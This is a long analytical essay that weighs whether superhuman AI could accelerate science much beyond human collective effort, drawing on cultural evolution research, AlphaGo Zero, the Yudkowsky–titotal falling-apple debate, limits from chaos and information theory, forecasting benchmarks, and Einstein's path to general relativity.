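In the LSE press release *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna concludes that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". His evidence comes from studies that compare large groups with small ones, or connected groups with isolated ones. They don't compare cleverer members with less clever ones, so they can't show whether being social helps more than being smart.

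Henrich's equation even suggests that intelligence could be very valuable. He writes that α, the typical loss when people copy a skill, depends partly on how well they infer the skill from watching it. In the fishing-net example, increasing the population from 500 to 5,000 adds 2.3 to the change in each generation. Cutting the typical loss by less than a third, from 8 to 5.7, would have the same effect as this tenfold increase, provided learners' results still varied as much. The numbers are only illustrative, but population enters the equation through its logarithm, so each additional gain of the same size takes many more people than the last.

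Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute innovation mainly to luck, new combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. They note that at least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Another of their examples is Charles Goodyear, who discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally brought some into contact with a hot stove. But the accident alone doesn't explain the discovery, because Goodyear recognised what had happened only because he already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they are relying on examples and that nobody has systematically measured how much innovation depends on luck.

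*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) cites better data on cultural variety, from a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940. The study found that more populous counties produced more patents per person, and that the effect was larger in counties with a wider variety of surnames, a rough measure of differences in background. People with the same surname also patented more in more diverse counties. Talented people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also looked at the routes of new railways and at immigration that followed foreign famines. This evidence makes it more likely that the surroundings made people inventive, but it doesn't show that individual ability was unimportant.

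### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky usually answers arguments against superhuman intelligence by asking why they don't also rule out humans. Chimpanzees have bodies and environments too, but even the smartest don't build rockets, while people have walked on the Moon. If a somewhat different brain made that much difference once, he sees no reason why another improvement couldn't do the same.

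Culture complicates comparisons between adult humans and chimpanzees, because only the humans have absorbed one. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to separate intelligence from culture by testing children before they had much education. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a demonstration.

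| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. If humans were simply better at thinking in general, the children should have been ahead on both. The chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children were better at judging cause and effect before they acted. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans are born with special skills for learning from others, which let them acquire the rest of their skills from their culture.

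Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the experiment compared toddlers with much more mature animals. Ten-year-old children would have far outperformed them, but at that age it would be hard to separate the effects of brain growth from those of learning. A human also ran every test, so only the children were reading cues from a member of their own species.

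The LessWrong essay *Limits to Learning* goes further and says that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". The test results don't support this. The children were much better at working out how to do something by watching someone else, which is part of raw intelligence because it means drawing a correct conclusion from given information. Viki was also surrounded by human culture and could absorb very little of it.

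The gap may therefore come from both culture and better brains. A limited improvement in learning let knowledge accumulate, and people eventually used that knowledge to build rockets. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a modest change in a mind can have enormous consequences. But those consequences took a very long time to appear, and the change from almost no cumulative culture to a great deal may be possible only once, so a mind above the human level might not find another such threshold.

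Evidence from evolution also suggests that brains matter. Human brains tripled in size over a few million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous. Yudkowsky infers that additional brain tissue became more valuable over that period. Henrich and Muthukrishna think the extra capacity was mainly for learning from others, but their account also implies that the benefits of larger brains outweighed the disadvantages. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews studies of birds and primates showing that species with larger versions of certain brain regions innovate and use tools more. These are correlations, and *Animal and human innovation* notes that some researchers doubt whether a larger brain always means better thinking.

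### The narrow range of human brains

In response to the argument from high-IQ people, Yudkowsky argues that even the greatest geniuses had ordinary human brains. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. He also could not have inherited a complicated new mental ability that other people lack. If such an ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten (0.5¹⁰), too few for natural selection to assemble the ability efficiently. Complex abilities therefore spread through the whole species, and individuals differ mostly in small adjustments to the same machinery.

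If the differences between people are tiny compared with the possible differences between minds, there is good reason not to treat von Neumann as the limit of what intelligence can do. Optimists should also be careful with him, because his achievements would be no better a guide to a machine far beyond him than Sidis's disappointments. The returns to intelligence could rise steeply within the human range and flatten just above it, or rise slowly within that range and steeply above it.

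### AlphaGo Zero and Kasparov

Yudkowsky also gives an example of a single system surpassing an entire human tradition. People have studied the board game Go for centuries, and even the most talented person could not rediscover all that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's first AlphaGo began by learning from human games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human.

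AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no individual mind can outdo what a civilisation has learned about a subject. Yudkowsky thinks a similar system might learn to reason or do science in the same way, since humanity also taught itself. But humanity taught itself partly through experiments, which took time and materials. AlphaGo Zero could play a complete game in a computer with almost no time or materials, and the winner was always certain. Kelly's objection that a simulation leaves something out does not apply, because a simulated game of Go is a real game. *Limits to Learning* makes a similar point, that self-play supplied practically unlimited data, which is not available for most of the world.

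The program also learned inefficiently, playing about 4.9 million games in those three days. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need roughly 560 years to play that many. Its success is therefore good evidence that speed and easily repeated practice help, but weak evidence that a better thinker needs fewer observations. It is most relevant to fields where a computer can check answers easily, such as mathematics, and least relevant to questions like whether a drug extends life.

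Yudkowsky also cites a single chess game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with four chess masters to guide them. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently because they must communicate through slow speech, and that one slightly better mind can beat thousands working in parallel.

The result fits that explanation, but the match is a poor model of science. The World chose each move by vote, so a brilliant suggestion helped only if enough weaker players recognised it. Scientists can divide a problem into parts, work on them separately and adopt another laboratory's method after seeing it succeed. Kasparov was also a product of chess culture, with its books, coaches and recorded games. Both sides had access to much of that culture, so the match is evidence of what a talented and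 highly practised person can do with it, but not of what he could have done without it.

### When the machine starts with the culture

Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential, but rejects the conclusion that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He argues that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. He also disagrees with Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear, because scientists use each advance to build tools for the next. Quantum physics, for example, helped engineers make computers, which physicists now use for simulations. Barak expects most future acceleration to come from better tools rather than from imitation humans. His argument supports large gains from AI but doesn't settle how much raw intelligence would contribute.

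Chollet's comparison with a gifted person 10,000 years ago also fits modern AI badly. That person had no books, mathematics or scientific colleagues, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous collection of human writing, which for many models probably includes instructions for preparing nardoo. *Limits to Learning* compares this training to how children absorb a culture by imitation. It argues that once there is nothing left to imitate, an AI must fall back on slow trial and error like everyone else.

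This limit is real, but a model has knowledge of far more fields than any person. If new ideas come mainly from combining separate ideas, as Muthukrishna and Henrich believe, a system with knowledge of both materials science and immunology is unusually well placed to produce them. It still lacks what nobody has written down, such as much of the skill at Zeiss, and anything nobody has yet observed.

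Software can also pass on what it learns without the losses in Henrich's model. Yudkowsky points out that every human child has to start from nothing, whereas a program can copy its knowledge directly. With perfect copying, α and β are both zero, so skills don't decay but lucky mistakes don't improve them either. All progress in a population of identical programs would therefore have to come from invention. *Not by transmission alone* argues that researchers on cultural evolution have neglected invention in favour of copying.

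A million copies of one model might also share the same blind spots. Henrich and Muthukrishna warn that a population can be too closely connected, because everyone adopts an early solution before anyone has developed a better one. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely disappeared after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. Developers could train different models or give copies different information, but they would lose some of the advantage of sharing everything.

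More contributors help only if researchers can tell which contributions are worth copying. In May 2024, Chollet warned that using language models to generate a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow science down, a remark Willison quotes on his weblog. Henrich assumes in his model that every learner can identify the most skilled person, and a flood of plausible papers would make that much harder.

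## Thought experiments and mathematical limits on inference

No mind far above the human level is available to study, so both sides have also argued from thought experiments and mathematics. They disagree about how much any mind, however intelligent, could conclude from a given set of observations. In his 2008 short story "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky argues that a far more intelligent mind could conclude vastly more than people do.

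### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, about one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Over a month and a half, people record about four million changes, which turn out to form a picture with 256 rows and 512 columns. Another picture arrives every ten years.

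Physicists spend those decades looking for simple laws that could have produced the pictures. A complicated theory can fit any picture after the fact, so they show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. In the theory that survives, the pictures are projections of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second picture shows how the objects move and the third how their motion changes. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

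Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

The story illustrates this view but is not evidence for it, because Yudkowsky chose a message that a simple theory would fit. He also gives his physicists a planet of colleagues and ten years per picture, so much of their success comes from numbers and time rather than intelligence. The slow-witted aliens who sent the message later give people access to their internet, and people learn much of the aliens' physics from the papers on it. Even in the story, then, people rely on experiments, though the aliens carried them out.

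Three video frames of a falling apple are enough to calculate one value for its acceleration. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 5 millimetres by the second and about 16 more by the third. The difference between those distances gives the acceleration. A viewer would need a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant.

### Two apples half a metre apart

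In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long rebuttal. Titotal accepts that the first few images would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. From two pictures of an apple that had turned slightly, a machine could work out that the apple was a solid three-dimensional object. But each new image adds less, and the twenty-first would add little to the first twenty. Extra pixels don't help either if they carry no relevant information. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than one from a toy camera.

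According to Newton, all masses attract each other. A machine that watched two apples fall would see them drop side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law. The attraction is there but is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

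Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other, roughly a millionth of a pixel if the camera has a thousand pixels per metre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force as the other apple's gravity. titotal gives an acceleration ten times too small and says the apples would take five days to collide in empty space, when the right figure is about 1.2 days. Neither error affects the conclusion that a webcam couldn't detect the attraction.

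In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory. He used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a rod hanging from a fine wire, and shut the apparatus away from draughts. As titotal says, nobody performs such an experiment by accident.

The frames underdetermine the theory. They fit Newton's law, but also a world in which the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or in which objects accelerate downwards by nature. The camera could even be inside an accelerating spaceship, a possibility that Einstein used as a starting point for general relativity. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to suppose that an unseen object, about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, lies somewhere below it. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is even harder. In general relativity, a clock one metre higher than another runs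 faster by about one part in 10¹⁶, which is too small a difference to have a visible effect in a video of an apple.

### Short programs and prior probabilities

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a superintelligence wouldn't treat all these explanations alike, because some are simpler. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, shows how much work simplicity has to do here:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under theory A / probability of the evidence under theory B)

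If both theories predict the same three frames, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. They still depend only on the prior, which is how likely each theory seemed beforehand.

Yudkowsky takes his prior from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that assigns a probability to every computer program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting probability. If general relativity took 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it would start out 2²⁰ (about a million) times less likely and remain so until the machine received data that the two theories predict differently.

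Whether general relativity would take more bits than Newton's theory is disputed. In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one reader points out that Einstein's equation fits on a short line and might seem as natural as Newton's to a mind used to curved spaces. titotal replies that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant acceleration. The reader correctly answers that a law can be simple to state and still be slow to compute, but titotal then makes a better point, that the simplest theory depends on what else it has to explain. General relativity was a natural choice for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but three pictures of an apple give no reason to consider either.

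Another reader recalls an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has over seven million bits, which is more than enough data in quantity. But most of a program that reproduced the frame would describe the apple, the camera and the planet rather than the laws. Yet another reader suggests that a program with slightly wrong laws and a simpler description of the camera might be shorter overall, in which case Solomonoff induction would favour the wrong laws.

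The example pictures in titotal's post were also misleading by design. An artist had made both the apple and the grass with graphics software that used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so nobody could have recovered either theory from them. A reader objects that such software is much more complicated than the laws of physics, so a preference for simple programs needn't favour a simulated world. That is a fair reply to titotal's claim that simulations would have crude laws, but the pictures still contain no information about gravity.

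Much of the disagreement is over what "under direct consideration" means. A machine that considers every short program is already considering general relativity before it sees any frames, so on this reading the claim is true, but the footage of the apple adds nothing. If Yudkowsky meant that three frames would make general relativity at all likely compared with its rivals, titotal's arguments are convincing. The reader who defended Einstein's equation declines to defend the three-frame claim and thinks little depends on it.

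Yudkowsky's broader claim, that people extract far less from their observations than they could, doesn't depend on the apple example. But he compares people with Solomonoff induction, which, as he acknowledges, would need infinite computing power. The gap between Einstein and Solomonoff induction is therefore not a measure of how far a machine that someone could build would surpass Einstein.

### The smallest number of experiments

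Even when the right experiments are possible, intelligence cannot fully replace them. A yes-or-no test can at best split the remaining hypotheses into two equally likely halves, which provides one bit of information. Finding the true one among *N* equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least log₂ *N* tests. For a million hypotheses, log₂ *N* is about 19.9, so even a perfect reasoner needs 20 tests to be sure of finding the true one.

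Unreliable tests raise this minimum. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it provides at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

The researcher then needs about 38 tests (19.9/0.53), and a few more to be nearly certain. Other ways of working give very different totals:

| How the researcher works | Tests needed for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Tries the hypotheses one by one | About 500,000 on average |
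| Eliminates a quarter of those remaining with each test | About 48 |
| Eliminates half each time, but each test errs 10% of the time | About 38 |
| Eliminates half each time, without errors | 20 |
| Uses an instrument with 1,000 distinguishable readings | 2 |

Someone who tries the hypotheses one by one does 25,000 times as many tests as necessary, so a far better thinker could save that person almost all of the work. But a scientist whose experiments each eliminate a quarter of the possibilities does less than two and a half times the minimum number. For the hundred-day project described earlier, *r*, the share of experiments still needed, would be 0.00004 for the first researcher and about 0.42 for the second. Nobody has measured where real sciences lie between these extremes, so better thinking might save them a great many experiments or very few.

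Existing knowledge reduces the number of tests. Suppose earlier work makes it 50% likely that the answer is among eight of the million hypotheses. The researcher can first test whether it is one of the eight. If it is, three more tests identify it, and if not, about 20 more are needed. Counting the first test, the average is 12.5 instead of 20. An AI that interpreted the existing literature better than people do could reduce the number of experiments in this way.

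The last row of the table supports the sceptics. With an instrument that can show 1,000 different readings, two measurements can separate a million hypotheses, provided each hypothesis predicts a different pair of readings. No amount of intelligence could do that with two yes-or-no tests. But inventing the better instrument depends partly on intelligence.

These calculations assume that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the ideal test is possible. If nobody has thought of the true explanation, ruling out the others won't reveal it. The test that would halve the list might be unethical, or might need a collider that nobody has built. The calculations also leave out how long each test takes, so they don't address Kelly's point about slow experiments.

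### No free lunch

Chollet's 2017 argument that general intelligence does not exist rested partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods, including random guessing, do equally well on average across every possible problem. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky quotes Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial and regards citing it against AI as "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky uses a coin to illustrate a limit on inference. Three flips can come out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, then after two heads the third flip is still as likely to be tails as heads. The same would be true after a thousand heads in a row. In a world where every sequence was equally likely, nobody could learn anything from experience, however intelligent they were.

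The real world has patterns, and Laplace's rule is a simple way to use them. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the probability of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Over a thousand flips of a fair coin, someone using the rule would do about four bits worse than someone who always said 50%. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, they would do more than 500 bits better. Yudkowsky's point is that using the rule may lose something when there is no pattern to find, but the loss is small.

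Other methods are more general still. A person can notice that heads and tails alternate, which Laplace's rule would miss, and Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short enough program could produce. Scientists depend on such patterns, such as the fact that an electron has the same charge on the Moon as on Earth. So the theorem doesn't rule out one mind being better than another at nearly every problem in science, though it also gives no reason to expect that any mind will be.

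### Chaos and simulation

Chaos is a more serious limit because it applies to the real world. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos puts a low limit on how well even an unlimited intelligence could do some tasks. Its main example is the weather. Beyond about ten days, forecasts from detailed simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than the historical average.

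Better measurements extend a forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring today's conditions twice as accurately extends the forecast by two days. Measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Short-range weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate for decades, and Heninger and Johnson guess that exponential growth in computing power has been offsetting an exponential rise in difficulty. A superintelligence could not remove the errors completely, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure.

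Chaos prevents people from forecasting particular events, but most of science doesn't consist of such forecasts. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere very well even though they can't say whether it will rain in a month. Scientists can also predict the averages of many chaotic systems, such as the climate, although in some systems the averages shift unpredictably too. A drug might affect one patient unpredictably for similar reasons, but a trial could still measure how much it helped patients on average.

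People can also control things they can't predict. In a comment on Smith's July Noahpinion essay, a reader points out that most industrial controllers just measure how far a machine has strayed and correct it, with no deep understanding of the system. Similarly, an autopilot can hold a plane steady without a forecast of every gust.

Simulation faces a different limit, the amount of computation it requires. A mind that could simulate an experiment accurately wouldn't need to perform it. But an exact general description of *n* quantum particles that can each be in two states, such as electrons with spin up or down, takes 2ⁿ numbers, so each additional particle doubles the amount to store. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so even a superintelligence could not store them on any ordinary computer.

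Chemists seldom need the exact description. Density functional theory, the approximation they use most, tracks how densely electrons fill each region of space instead of every possible combination of their states. The computing time for a typical calculation rises with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so if 100 electrons take a minute, 1,000 take about 17 hours. The results are usually less accurate, and simple versions can get the band gap of a semiconductor, which determines the colour of an LED, wrong by a factor of two. With a more accurate method whose computing time rises with the fourth power, a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take nearly two years for 1,000.

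Finding a better approximation takes intelligence. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein without solving the quantum equations for its atoms, because it learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured. A more intelligent AI might find many more shortcuts like this. Nobody knows how many exist, and some will need experimental data to work.

Planning and scheduling raise similar difficulties. Another reader of Noahpinion notes that many of these problems, known as NP-hard, require exponentially more computing power to solve even slightly larger cases perfectly. But a different reader replies that software routinely solves very large examples of one such problem. The discouraging results concern the hardest cases, and the cases people care about are often easier.

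### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea of a ceiling to much more ordinary tasks. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is about a future in which AI behaves much like earlier technologies. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they say that few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations are severe enough for AI to "blow past human performance". On other tasks, they think most of the remaining error is irreducible and trained people are already close to the minimum error.

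Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. The best forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. No forecaster can do better on average without more information. Someone who says 60% instead can expect a score of 0.22. That is only 0.01 worse, but ten percentage points could matter a great deal to a campaign, so a small gap between two forecasters' scores doesn't prove that their forecasts are equally useful.

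The error is also irreducible only for a given set of information. A new poll would lower it, and so would an old record that nobody had consulted. An AI could therefore beat people at forecasting by finding more of the relevant facts, even if people already reasoned perfectly from the facts they had.

Forecasting contests have begun to test the prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On questions from prediction markets, a system by the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to make the comparison. The forecasting company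 Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that continually improving machines are competing against "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable over time.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench's forecasters with the market prices they saw before answering. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August, and none had reliably beaten those prices after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. This is consistent with a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, but a market price already combines many people's knowledge, and detecting a small improvement over it would take many questions.

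The results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, which allowed for AI matching them. They are also consistent with AI passing through the human level as it continues to improve. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the odds of AI going far beyond the best people at about 70 to 30.

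Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on box-office takings. Alexander replies to Reeves that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, professional forecasters improve on a guess of 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 in the sports study.

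Alexander then estimates how much better a forecaster could get. If a market of very good forecasters gave an event a 50% chance and the event happened, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He bases these figures on loose analogies, including one with the handicap that chess programs can now give grandmasters, so they are little more than educated guesses. If they are roughly accurate, each side is partly right, because AI could outperform the best human forecasters, but by a much smaller margin than it could outperform the best human chess players.

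Elections are a poor model for science because a scientist can run an experiment to get missing information, while a forecaster has to work with what is available. Irreducible error in one dataset is a reason to gather different data, and a more intelligent scientist might be better at choosing what to gather.

### How round is the ball?

Chollet argues that intelligence itself has an upper bound. In the March 2026 posts that Noahpinion reproduces, he compares intelligence to a ball that is already round, rather than a tower that someone could keep making taller. He accepts that smart people are not quite at the upper bound, but thinks further improvement becomes marginal at some point.

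Yudkowsky and Chollet agree that there is an upper limit but disagree sharply about how far people are from it. Towell takes the limit under Chollet's definition of intelligence to be Solomonoff induction, which is also Yudkowsky's standard. Towell supports Chollet by citing people's score of about 85% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. The score doesn't show how close people are to the limit, because he designed the puzzles so that people could solve them, and a better learner might need fewer examples or solve puzzles that no person can.

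Towell thinks that people are close to the limit only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool. He uses the no-free-lunch theorem against Chollet, arguing that no method can be best at every kind of problem. But the theorem supports his argument no better than it supported Chollet's, because it doesn't identify which real problems people are bad at. Towell's example of protein folding is more persuasive. A protein's shape depends on many interactions at once, and biologists tried for decades to predict it before AlphaFold. Chollet could answer that people built AlphaFold, so it counts as one of their tools.

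Even if people were close to the limit at each step of their reasoning, the remaining gap might matter over a long project. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher makes 50 decisions correctly. Someone who is right 95% of the time succeeds in about 8% of such projects (0.95⁵⁰), while someone who is right 99% of the time succeeds in about 61%, nearly eight times as often. This example exaggerates the advantage in most fields, because scientists can usually notice a mistake and go back. It would be most realistic where mistakes stay hidden until an expensive final test, as in drug development.

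### Three ways around a ceiling

Smith raised the possibility of a ceiling a year before Chollet's posts. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but, Smith supposes, would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" when choosing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can choose lunch much better than a thoughtful person can. In his July 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who says that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts. Sosin thinks reasoning works extremely well in mathematics and programming, where the gaps are smooth and answers are easy to check, and much less well in complex systems.

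Smith nevertheless gives three reasons to expect large gains from AI. One is that companies can keep adding data centres and robots, which he calls smart matter. A reader objects that machines wear out and bring diminishing returns, so companies eventually stop building them. Smith agrees. He expects each person to end up with many more machines, but he doesn't expect output to grow without limit.

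His second reason is that AI might learn the unwritten skills of organisations like Zeiss from recordings of their workers. He also cites Chinese firms that refine rare earths, metals that are hard to separate. These firms have accumulated small chemical tricks over four decades, and Smith hopes that AI could suggest similar ones for a rival plant to try. A reader replies that a recording shows what workers do but not why. Many of the suggestions would also fail, as Smith expects, so the plant would still have to test them one batch at a time.

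The third reason is the most relevant to science. Linguists and programmers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer use language, with little success. Language models now write fluently, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suspects that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may have similar regularities, too complicated for a person to grasp but not too chaotic to be useful. He calls them "cloud laws". If they exist, he says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools can match AI, because people have to simplify a pattern before they can explain it to each other.

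Smith attributes this advantage to a computer's capacity for data rather than to intelligence. But if a machine finds a true pattern in data where the best scientists see none, it has drawn a better conclusion from the same information, which is what raw intelligence means here. Cloud laws would therefore be evidence against a ceiling at the human level, not just a way to make progress despite one.

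They might also make data scarcer. Developers train language models on trillions of words, and few other subjects have records on that scale. If 200 countries reported their economic output every quarter for 80 years, they would produce only 64,000 figures, many of them closely related. An AI looking for the cloud laws of economics could exhaust the historical data while it still had many hypotheses to test. Plasma physicists are better placed because they can get more data by running another experiment.

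## General relativity as a test case, and attempts to repeat it with AI

General relativity, the theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, is the best-known example of a discovery made largely by thinking. Einstein began work on it in 1907 and published the final equations in November 1915. No new experiment prompted him, and astronomers first confirmed one of his new predictions in 1919. People who expect a lot from intelligence cite the theory for that reason, while sceptics reply that he relied on measurements and mathematics that others had taken centuries to produce. AI researchers have begun trying to repeat the discovery with models trained only on old texts.

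### What Einstein had and lacked

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity describes space and time for observers moving at constant velocity. It assumes that all such observers find the same laws of physics and measure the same speed of light. It implies that no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly over any distance. Einstein faced this conflict in 1907, when a journal editor asked him to write a review of relativity. The Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy recounts the episode in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), following the historian John Norton.

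Einstein's next step started from the long-known fact that an object's inertial mass equals its gravitational mass. Inertial mass, *m*<sub>i</sub>, measures how hard the object is to accelerate, and gravitational mass, *m*<sub>g</sub>, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory gives *m*<sub>i</sub>*a* = *m*<sub>g</sub>*g*, so all objects fall with the same acceleration only if the two masses are equal. Newton confirmed the equality with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös eventually confirmed it to about one part in a billion, but nobody could explain it.

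Einstein realised that a man falling off a roof would feel no gravity, because anything he let go of would fall beside him. Similarly, someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. For falling objects, both conclusions follow from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Einstein went further and guessed that no experiment inside a small box, even one with light, could distinguish acceleration from gravity. Physicists call this the equivalence principle. Einstein later recalled that he had not seriously doubted the equality of the masses even before he learned of Eötvös's experiments.

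Einstein deduced from the equivalence principle that gravity slows clocks and bends light. In 1911 he calculated that starlight passing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The correct figure is about 1.75, because space near the Sun is also curved, which can't be deduced from the equivalence principle alone.

Einstein didn't know the mathematics he needed to describe curvature, so in 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. Grossmann introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had founded in 1854 and Italian mathematicians had since turned into a practical method of calculation. Within months the two had written down equations very close to the right ones, but they rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. In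 1913 they instead published equations that had no clear geometric meaning.

Einstein gave up that theory in 1915. In November he submitted four papers in four weeks, and the last contained the final equations:

*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

The observation that best tested the theory in 1915 was also old. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 574 arcseconds per century, and the pull of the other planets explains only about 531 of them. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in 1859, and astronomers later suspected an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. By 1882 they had measured the unexplained part as 43 arcseconds. In general relativity, the extra shift per orbit is

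6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)] ≈ 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians ≈ 0.1035 arcseconds

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how elongated the orbit is. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

| Step | What Einstein worked out | What he took from others |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence principle, 1907 | That gravity and acceleration are alike for all of physics | Evidence that all objects fall alike |
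| Light and clocks, 1907–1912 | That gravity affects both | Little that was new |
| Curved space and time, 1912–1913 | That gravity could be geometry | Riemann's geometry and Grossmann's help |
| Final equations, 1915 | What was wrong with his 1913 theory | The same mathematics |
| Mercury, 1915 | The 43 arcseconds | Long records of the planet's position |
| Bending of starlight, 1919 | The predicted angle | Photographs from two British eclipse expeditions |

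### Why both sides claim the case

By 1907, all the measurements and nearly all the mathematics that Einstein would later use already existed. Someone who knew Riemann's geometry and avoided Einstein's mistake of 1912–13 might have finished the theory years earlier. The mathematician David Hilbert, who heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915, was close to the same equations by November. Better thinking could therefore have led to the discovery sooner, without any new data.

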